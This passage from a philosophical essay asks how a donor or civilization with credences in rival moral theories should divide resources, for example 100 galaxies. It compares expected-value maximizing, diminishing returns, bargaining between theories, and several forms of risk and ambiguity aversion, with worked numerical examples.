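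The foundation illustrates what this implies with ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does X amount of good on an ordinary worldview, dividing the money evenly achieves 5X on the best worldview and X on each of the other nine, for a total of 14X. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview gives it ten times as much money but only doubles its 5X, for a total of 10X.

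The best division is uneven, though. With *h* at about 0.7, the formula gives the best worldview about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of roughly 15.7X. An even split beats concentration only while the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. If it were 1,000 times as good, an even split would achieve 1,009X and concentration 2,000X. Open Philanthropy accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

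It also argues that the chance of error strengthens the case for spreading money. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews is worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. An even split then achieves at least 1,008X, while concentrating on the apparent best achieves about 208X on average. Because every worldview has one chance in ten of being the valuable one, the expected value of each rises to just over 100X. The apparent best is then only about 3% ahead, so the foundation gives up almost nothing by spreading its money. A funder who was confident about which worldview was a thousand times more valuable would not have this reason to spread. All these figures also depend on the assumption that the good done on different worldviews can be compared, and Open Philanthropy doubts that it always can.

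A forum post, *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, shows why returns might have constant elasticity. A donor might fund the most cost-effective opportunities first and work her way down. If opportunities follow a power law, each doubling of cost-effectiveness reduces the amount of money that such opportunities can absorb by the same factor. If that factor is four, the donor has to spend four times as much before her next pound does half as much good, so *h* is 0.5. If it is two, she only has to spend twice as much, and *h* is 1.

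According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used an *h* of 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to money directed by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and later treated returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. With equal stakes and 60% credence in A, an *h* of 0.375 would give A about 75% of the resources, while logarithmic returns would give it 60%. The post's author admits not knowing which distributions are realistic, and chose a power law partly because it makes the mathematics easy.

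Owen Cotton-Barratt argues for logarithmic returns on different grounds. When a problem's difficulty is unknown, he argues, the expected benefits of working on it often grow roughly as the logarithm of the resources invested. For example, if a problem is as likely to take between £1 million and £2 million to solve as between £2 million and £4 million, then raising the budget from £1 million to £2 million adds the same chance of success as raising it from £2 million to £4 million. This model fits research better than cash transfers to the global poor, where Open Philanthropy sees little sign of diminishing returns. None of these estimates shows how the value of additional galaxies would diminish.

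### What others have already spent

If a theory starts with nothing, logarithmic returns imply that a maximizer would always give it something, even if her credence in it were one in a billion. A reader of the forum post points out that the first opportunities produce infinite value if *h* is 1 or more. This seems to be a flaw in the formula rather than a fact about ethics, and it disappears once we count the resources a cause already has.

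Suppose other donors have already spent £10 million on each of two causes, returns are logarithmic, the stakes are equal, and a new donor has 60% credence in the theory that favours the first cause. Her next million is worth 0.6/10 on the first and 0.4/10 on the second. These values become equal only when the first cause has £15 million. If she has less than £5 million, she should give all of it to the first cause, even though returns to that cause are diminishing. If she has £20 million, she should give £14 million to the first and £6 million to the second, bringing the totals to £24 million and £16 million. The 60–40 ratio applies to the total money in the two causes, and her own donations match it only if the causes' existing funding was already split 60–40.

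This is why diminishing returns give small donors little reason to split. Open Philanthropy recommends its approach to large funders, but not to an individual who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. The civilization with 100 galaxies is at the other extreme, because nobody else has devoted any galaxies to either use.

Even for the largest funder, whether shares match credences depends on both the returns and the stakes. With equal stakes and no prior spending, A's share equals *p* for every value of *p* only if *h* = 1. Other combinations of rate and stakes can produce a match at one particular credence. If *h* is 2 and A's stakes are 1.5 times as high as B's, a credence of 0.6 in A gives A 60% of the resources, but raising the credence to 0.7 raises A's share only to about 65%. Diminishing returns are a good reason for a maximizer to split, but Kaczmarek and colleagues are therefore right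 that maximizing supports proportional splitting only by coincidence or when returns diminish at exactly the right rate.

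## What if one theory claims far higher stakes?

The exchange rate between theories can matter as much to a maximizer as her credences. Doubling B's stakes, for example, led her to reallocate all 100 galaxies. Without an exchange rate, she can't work out what to do.

Comparing total and average utilitarianism shows how much the decision can depend on the rate. Suppose nine billion people have 50 units of well-being each, and a policy would add another billion people with 40 units each. The policy would raise the total by 40 billion units and lower the average from 50 to 49. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, a maximizer should adopt the policy unless she thinks the average view is more than 40 billion times as likely to be true as the total view.

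She could instead count the one-unit fall in the average as a loss of one unit for each of the nine billion people already alive. At that rate, she should adopt the policy if her credence in the total view is above 18%. The threshold rises to 20% if she counts the ten billion people who would be alive afterwards, and to 71% if she picks a rate of 100 billion. Nothing in either theory favours one of these rates over the others.

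### Is there a common scale?

MacAskill and colleagues believe there are facts about such rates. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes their proposal as a universal scale of choiceworthiness that exists independently of any moral theory and on which many theories can place their options. Two theories could then rank everything identically and differ only in how much everything matters. MacAskill and colleagues call the higher-stakes theory an amplification of the other. Gustafsson, by contrast, considers an amplification to be the same theory with different numbers.

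The main evidence for a common scale is that people seem to compare stakes across theories easily. Baker describes someone with one-third credence in Kantian ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism, who could tell a lie to avoid a trivial awkward moment. The lie is slightly better than the truth on utilitarianism but a serious wrong on Kantian ethics. Intuitively, more is at stake on the Kantian view, and she should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is probably right.

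Two theories seem easiest to compare when they agree about something. Both of Susan's views about the chimpanzee, for example, place the same value on a human's welfare, which gives them a common unit. But partial agreement doesn't always settle the exchange rate between the theories. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, considers someone who is certain that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but unsure how much more.

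Suppose she can give one unit of welfare to a badly off person or four units to a well-off person. She is evenly split between a mild view, on which a unit matters twice as much for the badly off person, and a strong view, on which it matters ten times as much. If both views place a value of 1 on a unit for the well-off person, helping the badly off person is worth 2 or 10, an average of 6, and helping the well-off person is worth 4. If both views place a value of 1 on a unit for the badly off person, helping that person is worth 1, and helping the well-off person is worth 2 or 0.4, an average of 1.2. Both ways of comparing the views seem natural, but helping the badly off person is better on the first and worse on the second.

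Makins calls this difficulty the Scale Problem. Brian Hedden has discussed it, and Gustafsson's objection about total and average utilitarianism is a version of it. Gracely and John Broome object that theories conceive of morality too differently to be compared, which Makins calls the Reference Problem. A universal scale would solve both problems, but Makins thinks its defenders still have to explain what the scale is and why we should believe in it. Intuitions like the one about lying provide some support, but they are so rough that few people could say whether the Kantian stakes are ten times higher or ten thousand times higher. A rough comparison is enough to decide against the lie, but not to allocate the galaxies, because the whole allocation reverses when B's stakes pass 1.5 times A's.

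One proposed remedy is normalization, such as the variance method that MacAskill and colleagues favour, which aims to give equally credible theories equal influence.

### A tiny credence in enormous stakes

Even if there is a common scale, using it can lead to strange results. In a case called Lives or Souls, a donor is about to save a child's life by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. She then sees evidence that the Against Hell Foundation reliably converts people to a religion which teaches that conversion saves them from eternal damnation. She has almost no faith in the religion.

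*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives numbers for a similar case. The donor's credence in the religion is one in a million, but if it is true, converting one person is as good as saving a billion lives. Converting someone therefore has the expected value of saving a thousand lives, while the alternative saves one. If that ratio holds for every pound, a donor who maximizes expected value gives her whole budget to conversion.

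Philosophers call this fanaticism, which means letting a tiny credence in enormous stakes determine one's choices. Diminishing returns barely help, since conversion still gets 99.9% of the money with logarithmic returns on both sides, and 97% at *h* = 2. A more sceptical donor could lower her credence to one in a trillion, but somebody could then describe a religion with even higher stakes.

Infinite stakes create a worse problem. If an agent has some credence in a theory on which an act is infinitely good and some in another on which it is infinitely bad, the act's expected choiceworthiness is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that unless someone solves this problem, it "simply breaks" their rule. Some mathematical alternatives to ordinary infinity make the sums well defined, but Baker points out that any ordinary fraction of an infinite value still outweighs every finite value.

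Amplifications create a related problem for allocating the galaxies. Suppose the civilization thinks A and B might each have an amplified version, on which everything matters a thousand times as much. If 1% of its credence in each theory goes to the amplified version, the stakes rise equally and A still gets every galaxy. But if the figure is 1% for B and only 0.5% for A, a galaxy is worth about 4.4 in B's use and 3.6 in A's, so B gets all 100 galaxies. Baker argues that a theory and its amplifications have the same verdicts and explanations, and are about equally simple, so people can choose between them only by raw intuition. The half-point difference that moves every galaxy from A to B would then have no other basis.

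### Is fanaticism a problem for everyone?

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises under factual uncertainty. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger offers someone an astronomical reward for her wallet. She almost certainly won't get it, but if the promised reward is large enough, maximizing expected value requires her to hand over the wallet. They think the best solution to the factual problem will probably also be the best solution to the moral one, so fanaticism is no special reason to reject maximizing under moral uncertainty.

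Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. One is to hold that a rational person's preferences have an upper limit, so no reward could be astronomically good for them. But people can't impose a limit on a moral theory that doesn't have one. Under total utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, so anyone with some credence in it also has some credence in unlimited stakes.

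She could instead convert every theory's values into scores that level off at 100. In Baker's example, a moderate theory rates one option at 10 and another at 5, while a fanatical theory rates them at 5 and 1,000,000. If she has a credence of one in 100,000 in the fanatical theory, the second option has an expected value of about 15, compared with about 10 for the first. After the conversion, the second option's expected score falls to about 5, while the first's stays at about 10. But the conversion hides differences that seem important. Suppose 100,000 points are at stake on a theory with 49% credence and 10,000 on a theory with 51%. Both amounts become about 100, so she follows the more probable theory even though ten times as much is at stake on the other.

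She might also wonder whether to convert the values at all. If she has some credence in the unconverted rule, the fanatical option is vastly more important according to that rule, and the original problem returns at a higher level. One way out, which Baker mentions but doesn't develop, is to hold that people should follow the correct decision theory whatever their doubts about it.

Another solution to Pascal's Mugging is to ignore possibilities that we know to be false, even if our credence in them isn't zero. We probably know that the mugger is lying. But Baker thinks nobody knows that all high-stakes moral theories are false, since these include absolute prohibitions on killing and every amplification of every theory. I find this his most persuasive point, because an outlandish factual claim usually fits the evidence badly, whereas an amplified theory fits it as well as the original.

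Baker also rejects normalization. He imagines someone who splits her credence evenly between Peter Singer's view that people should give up a great deal to relieve famine and Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, she should put far more of her resources into relieving famine than into bowling and drinking White Russians. But normalizing the two theories gives them equal influence. Normalization therefore prevents fanaticism only by removing the sensitivity to stakes that made maximizing attractive.

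None of this proves that maximizing is wrong, and Baker doesn't claim it does. A maximizer could accept the fanatical conclusions, but Baker warns that the maximizer would then have to search religion and mysticism for theories with ever larger infinities.

Makins suggests keeping the formula but changing its inputs. The agent asks how strongly she would want each option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the option has on that theory. Her answers share a scale because they all measure the strength of one person's desires, and she need not want something a billion times as much because it has a billion times the value on some theory. The drawback is that the exchange rate between theories now depends on her own motivation. Makins accepts this because he is only describing how people can best pursue what they care about, but his approach offers little help to someone who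 wants to know how much she should care.

### Bargaining without an exchange rate

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a rule that needs no exchange rate between theories. Each theory has an imagined representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal that each prefers by her own theory's standards. In Lives or Souls, the religious representative owns £1 of a £1 million budget and has nothing to offer in exchange for more. A theory with a one-in-a-million credence would get a ten-thousandth of one galaxy, however high its stakes.

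When a deal is possible, the rule selects the one with the largest product of the representatives' gains. For example, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which she should fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and she should fund contraception. If each representative funds her favourite cause, the effects cancel out. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the proportions of Jane's money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. The gains from a deal are then

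total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

Giving everything to malaria nets yields a gain of 3 on each theory and a product of 9, the highest possible. If we multiply anti-natalism's values by ten, its gain becomes −100f + 100c + 30m. The product for every division rises tenfold, so nets, now at 90, are still the best deal. This property is called scale invariance. A maximizer would fund nets in the original case, but afterwards she would give everything to contraception, which scores 45 against 16.5 for nets.

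Plant applies the same idea to demanding theories. Maximizing pushes someone with 10% credence in Singer's view, and the rest in common-sense morality, toward giving away most of what she has. Under bargaining, she gives roughly 10% of her resources, or perhaps a little more, since common-sense morality also recommends some charity.

### Does bargaining ignore something important?

Baker favours bargaining partly because it isn't fanatical, but his objection to normalization seems to apply to bargaining too. Someone evenly split between Singer's view and Dudeism would give the Dudeist representative half of her money. This may be less absurd than it sounds, because bowling and cocktails are cheap, and the representative might not mind if the rest went to famine relief. But a trivial theory could also be linear, so that each extra pound spent on bowling added the same tiny amount of value,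 and its representative would then spend the whole half on bowling.

Plant replies that bargaining does respond to stakes, because representatives can trade across decisions. In his example, someone has 40% credence in a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in a view on which it is permissible. The representative of the permissive view could agree to a salad in return for more charity work later. So bargaining can respond to how much one decision matters compared with another on the same theory, but it still doesn't respond if everything matters more on one theory than on another.

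Whether that is a defect depends on why the stakes are higher. If they are higher only because someone has multiplied a theory's values by a thousand, there is no obvious reason to give the theory more money, and scale invariance is an advantage. But suppose two views agree completely about humans, and one also counts the suffering of trillions of insects. That view has higher stakes because it counts more individuals, and the value both views place on human welfare gives a natural way to compare their stakes. Bargaining ignores the difference here too, which is harder to defend.

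Bargaining also doesn't prevent fanaticism within a theory. Lives or Souls is a slightly misleading example because whether hell exists is a factual question, and almost any moral theory would treat saving someone from it as enormously important. A utilitarian representative who maximizes expected value and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that hell exists might spend her own share on conversions. Plant thinks it is reasonable to gamble on a small chance of saving a billion lives, but not to pay for something that is probably worthless. That distinction supports treating moral and factual doubts differently only if we can separate them, and the religious case shows how easily they mix.

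### Present people and the long-term future

The choice of rule could have large practical effects. Plant describes someone with 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which makes reducing risks to humanity's survival the priority, and 40% in a view that we should make people happy but have no reason to create happy people, which makes helping the poor the priority. On total utilitarianism, reducing the risks does hundreds of times more good per pound than helping the poor. Suppose it does 300 times as much, the other view gives it no value, and both theories value poverty relief equally. Someone who maximizes expected value would then fund risk reduction even with only 1% credence in total utilitarianism, because its expected value would be three times that of poverty relief.

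Plant concludes that maximizing pushes almost everyone towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the moral priority, while bargaining supports dividing the money 60–40. He adds that someone certain of total utilitarianism could still reject longtermism if she thinks nobody can predictably influence the distant future. He also notes that bargaining requires anyone with some credence in longtermist views to devote some resources to those views, which longtermists might regard as a partial victory.

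Donors have had a similar argument online. One imagined having 10% credence that only the present generation matters and 90% credence that all generations matter equally, which gives a malaria charity an expected value of

0.1 × (short-term effects) + 0.9 × (all effects).

The donor concluded that effects on the far future still dominate. Another person replied that the scaling factors are arbitrary, since one could add theories on which something is infinitely important. This person preferred to divide resources among the views in proportion to their credence and allow trades between them. A third suggested rating the best possible state at 1 and the worst at −1 on every theory, but total utilitarianism has no best possible state.

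The charge of arbitrariness seems too strong for the two views in the formula, because they can agree about the value of saving someone alive today. It is much more convincing for theories that have nothing in common. Infinite stakes raise a separate objection, because a theory that claims them could still dominate the calculation even with a well-founded exchange rate.

### If there is no exchange rate

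Some people see the lack of an exchange rate as a reason to split, and Open Philanthropy partly relies on it. It does weaken one argument against splitting, that backing theory A scores higher than a 60–40 division, because that argument assumes the two theories' values can be added together. Without a rate, we can say only that moving a galaxy from one use to the other is better on one theory and worse on the other. But that is true of every division, including 100–0, so it doesn't favour splitting. My Favourite Theory doesn't need a rate either.

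Partial knowledge of the rate gives a clearer reason to split. Suppose the civilization knows only that a galaxy matters either equally on A and B or twice as much on B as on A. For each division, the table shows the expected score in A's units and how far the score could fall short of the best one possible at the same rate.

| Division between A's use and B's use | Score if stakes are equal | Score if B's stakes are doubled | Largest shortfall |
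|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 60 / 40 | 52 | 68 | 12 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 70 | 10 |
| 0 / 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

A cautious civilization might choose the even split, which has the smallest shortfall. But if it measures the scores in B's units instead, the figures in the third column halve, and the division with the smallest shortfall becomes about 67–33. The choice still depends on the units if the civilization averages the two possible rates. If the rates are equally likely, a maximizer who uses A's units may choose any division, while one who uses B's units must give all 100 galaxies to A's use.

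## Does aversion to risk justify a split?

A maximizer's rule is risk-neutral, so she gives no weight to the guarantee that splitting the galaxies provides. Baker illustrates risk neutrality with a choice between $49 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Someone who maximizes expected dollars takes the coin toss, which is worth $50 on average, while a risk-averse person may take the $49. Baker adds that MacAskill and colleagues are open to versions of their rule that aren't risk-neutral.

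### Four kinds of caution

People who call a split "cautious" can mean different things. A moral theory may itself be risk-averse, ranking 50 happy galaxies for certain above an even chance of 100 or none. A person may be risk-averse about which theory is true, and accept a lower average across theories to avoid a terrible result on one of them. She may be ambiguity-averse, disliking reliance on probabilities she can't estimate precisely. Or she may hate the possibility that her own contribution turns out worthless, even if the world is doing well without it. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, a report on choosing between charitable causes, separates three similar attitudes: avoiding the worst outcomes, making a difference and avoiding ambiguity.

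Risk aversion inside a theory has no direct effect on how the galaxies are divided, since the civilization knows exactly what each use will produce. It can still matter if it affects the choiceworthiness the theory assigns. Lloyd considers a theory whose aversion to gambles is represented by a choiceworthiness function that flattens as the theory gets more resources. Suppose A's choiceworthiness is ten times the square root of its number of galaxies, so that 50 galaxies are worth 71 and 100 are worth 100, while B's stays linear. A maximizer then gives A only 56 galaxies, because A has diminishing returns.

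In what follows, both theories are linear and the caution belongs to the person deciding.

### Flattening the value of outcomes

The standard way to represent a cautious person is to convert the value of each outcome into utility, using a function that flattens as value rises, and then to maximize expected utility. With a square root, the civilization maximizes

0.6 × √a + 0.4 × √(100 − a),

where *a* is again the number of galaxies put to A's use. The best division is 69–31. With a logarithm it is 60–40. The formula for diminishing returns gives the same answers at equal stakes, because it makes no difference to the mathematics whether the fiftieth galaxy adds less value or the civilization cares less about the value it adds.

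The logarithm also keeps the best division at 60–40 whatever the exchange rate, because multiplying all of B's values by a thousand, for example, adds the same constant to the score of every division. This is the closest that risk aversion comes to a general argument for proportional splitting. But the argument works only for one exact degree of caution, and there is no obvious reason why a cautious person should have that degree rather than a slightly higher or lower one.

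It also requires the civilization to start from nothing. If the rest of the universe is already worth 100 on each theory, A gets 80 galaxies under the logarithm, and if it is worth 200 or more, A gets all of them. This is because the more value is already secured, the less risk aversion matters when allocating a small additional amount.

### Giving extra weight to the worse outcome

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility keeps the values of outcomes the same but changes how much their probabilities count. The agent starts with the value of the worst possible outcome. She then adds each successive possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If r(p) = p², she is risk-averse, and a 60% chance of an improvement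 is weighted at only 0.36.

When at least half the galaxies go to A's use, the worse outcome is the one in which B is true, worth 100 − a. If A is true, the result is better by 2a − 100. The risk-weighted value of the division is therefore

(100 − a) + r(0.6) × (2a − 100).

With r(p) = p², backing A alone scores 36, a 60–40 split scores 47.2 and an even split scores 50. Giving B more than half lowers the score, so the civilization should divide the galaxies evenly.

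Milder risk aversion gives a different answer. If r(p) = p^1.2, then r(0.6) is about 0.54. Backing A alone scores 54, compared with 51 for the 60–40 split and 50 for the even one, so A gets everything. For *a* between 50 and 100, the score is again a straight line in *a*, so the best choice is 100 if r(0.6) is above one half and 50 if it is below. A 60–40 split can be among the best only if r(0.6) is exactly one half, in which case every division from 50–50 to 100–0 ties.

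### Minimizing regret

An option's regret under a moral theory is how far it falls short of the best available option if that theory is true. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If *a* of the 100 galaxies are put to A's use, the regret is 100 − *a* if A is true and *a* if B is true. The maximum regret is lowest at a 50–50 split, where it is 50, compared with 60 for a 60–40 split.

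The table shows how many of the 100 galaxies each rule devotes to A's use as credence in A rises, assuming equal stakes and nothing of value elsewhere.

| Rule | Credence 0.51 | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.75 | Credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of value | 52 | 69 | 90 | 99.7 |
| Logarithm of value | 51 | 60 | 75 | 95 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p^1.2 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
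| Minimax regret | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Minimax regret doesn't use credences, so it would leave 50 galaxies wild for the sake of a theory that the civilization considers 99% likely to be false. Few people would accept that. One could repair the rule by multiplying each regret by the credence in its theory. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the regrets become 0.6 × (100 − a) and 0.4a, which are equal at a 60–40 split. With two theories and equal stakes, the repaired rule always matches shares to credences, but the match doesn't hold in general. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three linear theories, the shares are 61.3, 35.5 and 3.2. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two theories and B's stakes doubled, the shares are 43 and 57.

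These results fit the remark by Kaczmarek and colleagues that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports their intuition about proportionality. A cautious person often has reason to split her resources, but the shares would usually match her credences only by coincidence.

### Credences that nobody can pin down

The figure of 0.6 may be more precise than anyone's doubts about morality. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe two urns, one containing 50 red and 50 black balls and the other containing 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. One model in the paper represents such a person with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. She calculates an option's highest and lowest expected values across that range and gives extra weight to the lowest.

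Suppose the civilization can only place its credence in A between 0.4 and 0.8. Backing A alone then has an expected value between 40 and 80. An even split has an expected value of 50 whatever the credence, so it removes the ambiguity. A civilization that considers only the lowest value will choose the even split, and one that puts less than three-quarters of the weight on the lowest value and the rest on the highest will give everything to A. The 60–40 split, with a range of 48 to 56, is never the single best option. If the credence range were 0.55 to 0.65, even the most cautious civilization would back A, since the lowest expected value of doing so would be 55.

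### Caution across theories still needs a common scale

Someone who lacks an exchange rate between A and B can't use risk aversion to avoid needing one. To insure against the worse outcome, she has to know which outcome is worse, which requires comparing how good things are if A is true with how good they are if B is true.

Most of these rules need more information than maximizing does. Adding 100 to every value on theory B, as if B counted something valuable that the civilization can't affect, doesn't change how B ranks the options or what a maximizer chooses. But the outcome if B is true is now worth 200 − *a*, which is never below *a*. The civilization that weights probabilities by p² therefore insures against A being true, and A's share goes from 50 galaxies to 100. Flattening the value of outcomes has the same problem, since a square root or a logarithm depends on where zero is. Minimax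 regret avoids it because regret is a difference within one theory, but it still needs a common unit across theories.

The choice of unit has odd effects too. If a galaxy counts twice as much on B as on A, the p² civilization puts 67 galaxies to A's use and leaves 33 wild, so that the result is worth about 67 whichever theory is true. B gets fewer galaxies because each one matters more. If a galaxy counts five times as much on B, B gets only 17, but just above 5.25 times it gets all 100. Minimax regret instead gives B more galaxies as its stakes rise, with 67 when they double. Someone who favors caution still has to choose between these rules, because raising a theory's stakes can reduce its share under one and increases it under the other.

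### Donors and investors

Splitting resources among moral theories looks like ordinary financial prudence. An investor who puts everything into one company might double her money or lose her home, and the loss would hurt her more than the gain would help. So she spreads her money over many companies, even if one of them has a slightly higher expected return.

Open Philanthropy considers the analogy with investing in its case against its own practice of dividing money among worldviews. It answers that a donor has much less to fear from failure than an investor does, because a grant that achieves nothing has no especially terrible consequences. The foundation therefore aims to be risk-neutral and justifies its splitting on other grounds. *Worldview Diversification*, published under the foundation's new name, Coefficient Giving, repeats that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. It adds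 that doubt about values goes much deeper than an investor's doubt about which asset will do best. That deeper doubt may be a reason to distrust expected-value calculations, but it isn't a reason to be risk-averse, and a risk-averse calculation needs the same doubtful comparisons.

A cautious investor protects themselves, while a donor gambles with benefits to other people. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) argues that because of this difference, someone choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should reject risk aversion and maximize expected welfare.

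A medical case makes the position attractive. A hundred patients have the same fatal disease, and a doctor has two drugs. There is a 60% chance that only the first drug works and a 40% chance that only the second does. If she gives everyone the first drug, each patient has a 60% chance of survival. If she gives each drug to half of them, chosen by lot, to avoid the risk that they all die, she can be sure that fifty will live, but each patient's chance falls to 50%. Every patient would want her to give everyone the first drug.

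The patients all want to survive and differ only in luck. In the galaxies case, nobody stands to gain from both the happy lives that A favours and the wilderness that B favours, so the civilization can't defend the gamble as a better deal for anyone. This weakens the argument against hedging between theories, but it doesn't give a reason to hedge.

### Wanting one's own gift to count

Greaves and colleagues think that many donors who appeal to risk are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. They imagine Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and two charities in mind, one distributing bed nets and the other treating children for worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, and that the nets are slightly better in expectation. If he splits the money, the chance that his giving achieves nothing might fall to 25%. That would reassure Mustafa, but it may not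 make the world as a whole any less risky, because his $1,000 is a tiny part of what affects it.

A coin-toss example shows how this attitude can lead a donor to choose a worse gamble. The table shows how good the world would be, with numbers adapted slightly from the original example.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady | 20 | 10 |
| Variable | 10 | 21 |

Steady gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and Variable gives it an even chance of 10 or 21. Variable is clearly better for the world because it stochastically dominates Steady: it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some. But a donor who subtracts what would have happened anyway (an even chance of 0 or 10) sees a guaranteed gain of 10 from Steady, and a gain of either 0 or 21 from Variable. If she is averse enough to making no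 difference, she chooses Steady.

The same attitude can lead a group to a worse outcome. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. Two safe projects would save four lives and do the harm twice, whereas two risky ones would be certain to save four lives and would do no harm. Each man still chooses the safe project because he doesn't want to be the one who saved nobody. Greaves and colleagues show that aversion to ambiguity in one's own contribution can make a group's outcome worse in the same way, although it needn't lead anyone to choose a stochastically dominated option.

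Donors who are unsure about morality can easily end up in this position. Suppose two donors have £50 million each, both have 60% credence in A, and money spent on one theory's cause is worthless on the other theory. Each divides her money evenly so that it can't all be wasted, and running two programmes costs each donor £1 million. Each cause then receives £49 million. If one donor had funded only A's cause and the other only B's, each cause would have received £50 million, which is better on both theories. So a reason for the group to hedge isn't necessarily a reason for each member to hedge.

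Greaves and colleagues don't conclude that such preferences are always wrong. They suggest that people may want their own lives to be meaningful, which is understandable but different from benevolence. They doubt, though, that a person can make her life more meaningful by pursuing benevolence in a self-defeating way.

### When nobody else fills the gaps

A civilization that controls all 100 galaxies has no one like Renzo to coordinate with. Greaves and colleagues note that a group can't defeat itself in this way if its members are averse to risk in the difference they make together, and a single decision-maker who controls everything is in the same position. The civilization also can't rely on other donors to support theory B if it backs A. A small donor has little reason to hedge her own gift, even if she is very cautious about the total, because what others do provides a large amount of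 background value, which the civilization may lack.

The comparison with bankruptcy therefore fits better at this scale than it does for a foundation. If the civilization backs A and B is true, it loses everything it could have achieved. But on a linear theory, losing 100 galaxies is only twice as bad as losing 50. Controlling everything gives someone who is already risk-averse about the total a stronger reason to split, but it gives a risk-neutral person no new reason to become risk-averse.

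Even for an agent with full control, caution about one's contribution differs from caution about the total. On theory B, the best use of a galaxy is to leave it wild, which is presumably what happens if the civilization does nothing. Doing nothing is therefore worth 100 if B is true and 0 if A is true. Compared with doing nothing, filling *a* galaxies with happy lives gains *a* if A is true and loses *a* if B is true. With r(p) = p², this difference has a risk-weighted value of −*a* + 0.36 × 2*a*, or −0.28*a*, so a civilization that is cautious about its contribution should leave every galaxy wild. That gives it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 100, while filling every galaxy would give it a 60% chance, so its choice is stochastically dominated even though no other agents are involved.

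*Better difference-making views*, an online essay, proposes several repairs. One is to stop treating inaction as the only baseline. Another is to sort the possible outcomes of acting and of doing nothing from worst to best before comparing them, so that it doesn't matter which outcome goes with which state of the world. In the galaxy example, sorting turns filling all the galaxies into an 80% chance of no difference and a 20% chance of gaining 100. With the same p² weighting, the civilization would then fill all 100 galaxies instead of none, but it still wouldn't split them.

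## Why should shares match credences?

Diminishing returns and caution can each justify a split, but the resulting shares match a person's credences only in special cases. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead start with the intuition that Jane should split her fortune between deworming pills and soup kitchens in proportion to her credences, and look for a theory that would explain it.

Their principle is the rule of proportional splitting, where "recommends" means "permits", so if a theory permits several uses, one may choose any of them.

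Jane's case suits the principle because the charities don't interfere with each other and the decision is high-stakes on both theories. If her donations mattered little on one theory and her diet mattered a great deal, it would seem odd to give that theory its exact share of the money and no extra influence over what she eats. The case of the hundred galaxies also suits the principle, because their uses are stipulated to be independent and few decisions could matter more on either theory.

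### Theories as owners

Kaczmarek and colleagues derive the principle from an imaginary market. In their bargaining rule, Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory has an imagined representative who owns a share of the resources proportional to the decision maker's credence in that theory. Each representative ranks outcomes exactly as her theory does. She may spend her share in any way open to the decision maker, or sign contracts with other representatives that benefit both sides. The decision maker should then do whatever the representatives would do between them.

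In the galaxies case, A's representative owns 60 galaxies and fills them with happy lives, while B's representative owns 40 and leaves them wild. Neither could gain by giving up a galaxy, so they make no contract and the division stays 60–40. In other cases a contract would benefit both sides, so the theory starts with shares that match the credences but may recommend a different final allocation.

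Plant and Lloyd, who later co-wrote the 2025 article, reached the idea separately in 2022. Plant called his version internal bargaining and compared it to two friends who want different food but would like to eat together. Lloyd's version, the Property Rights Theory, is more formal, and he reports that he read Plant's post only after finishing his first draft. His theory also covers moral theories that merely rank options, while the 2025 article is limited to those with interval scales.

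### If the representatives can't agree

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) had already modelled moral theories as bargainers in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Any such model needs a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties make no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without a deal. They suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the approach give sensible advice, and mention several candidates.

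One is a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence and the winner decides everything. Another is an imaginary outcome that is as bad for each theory as that theory's worst available option. A third is what would happen if the decision maker did nothing. In Moral Marketplace Theory, by contrast, each representative spends her own share.

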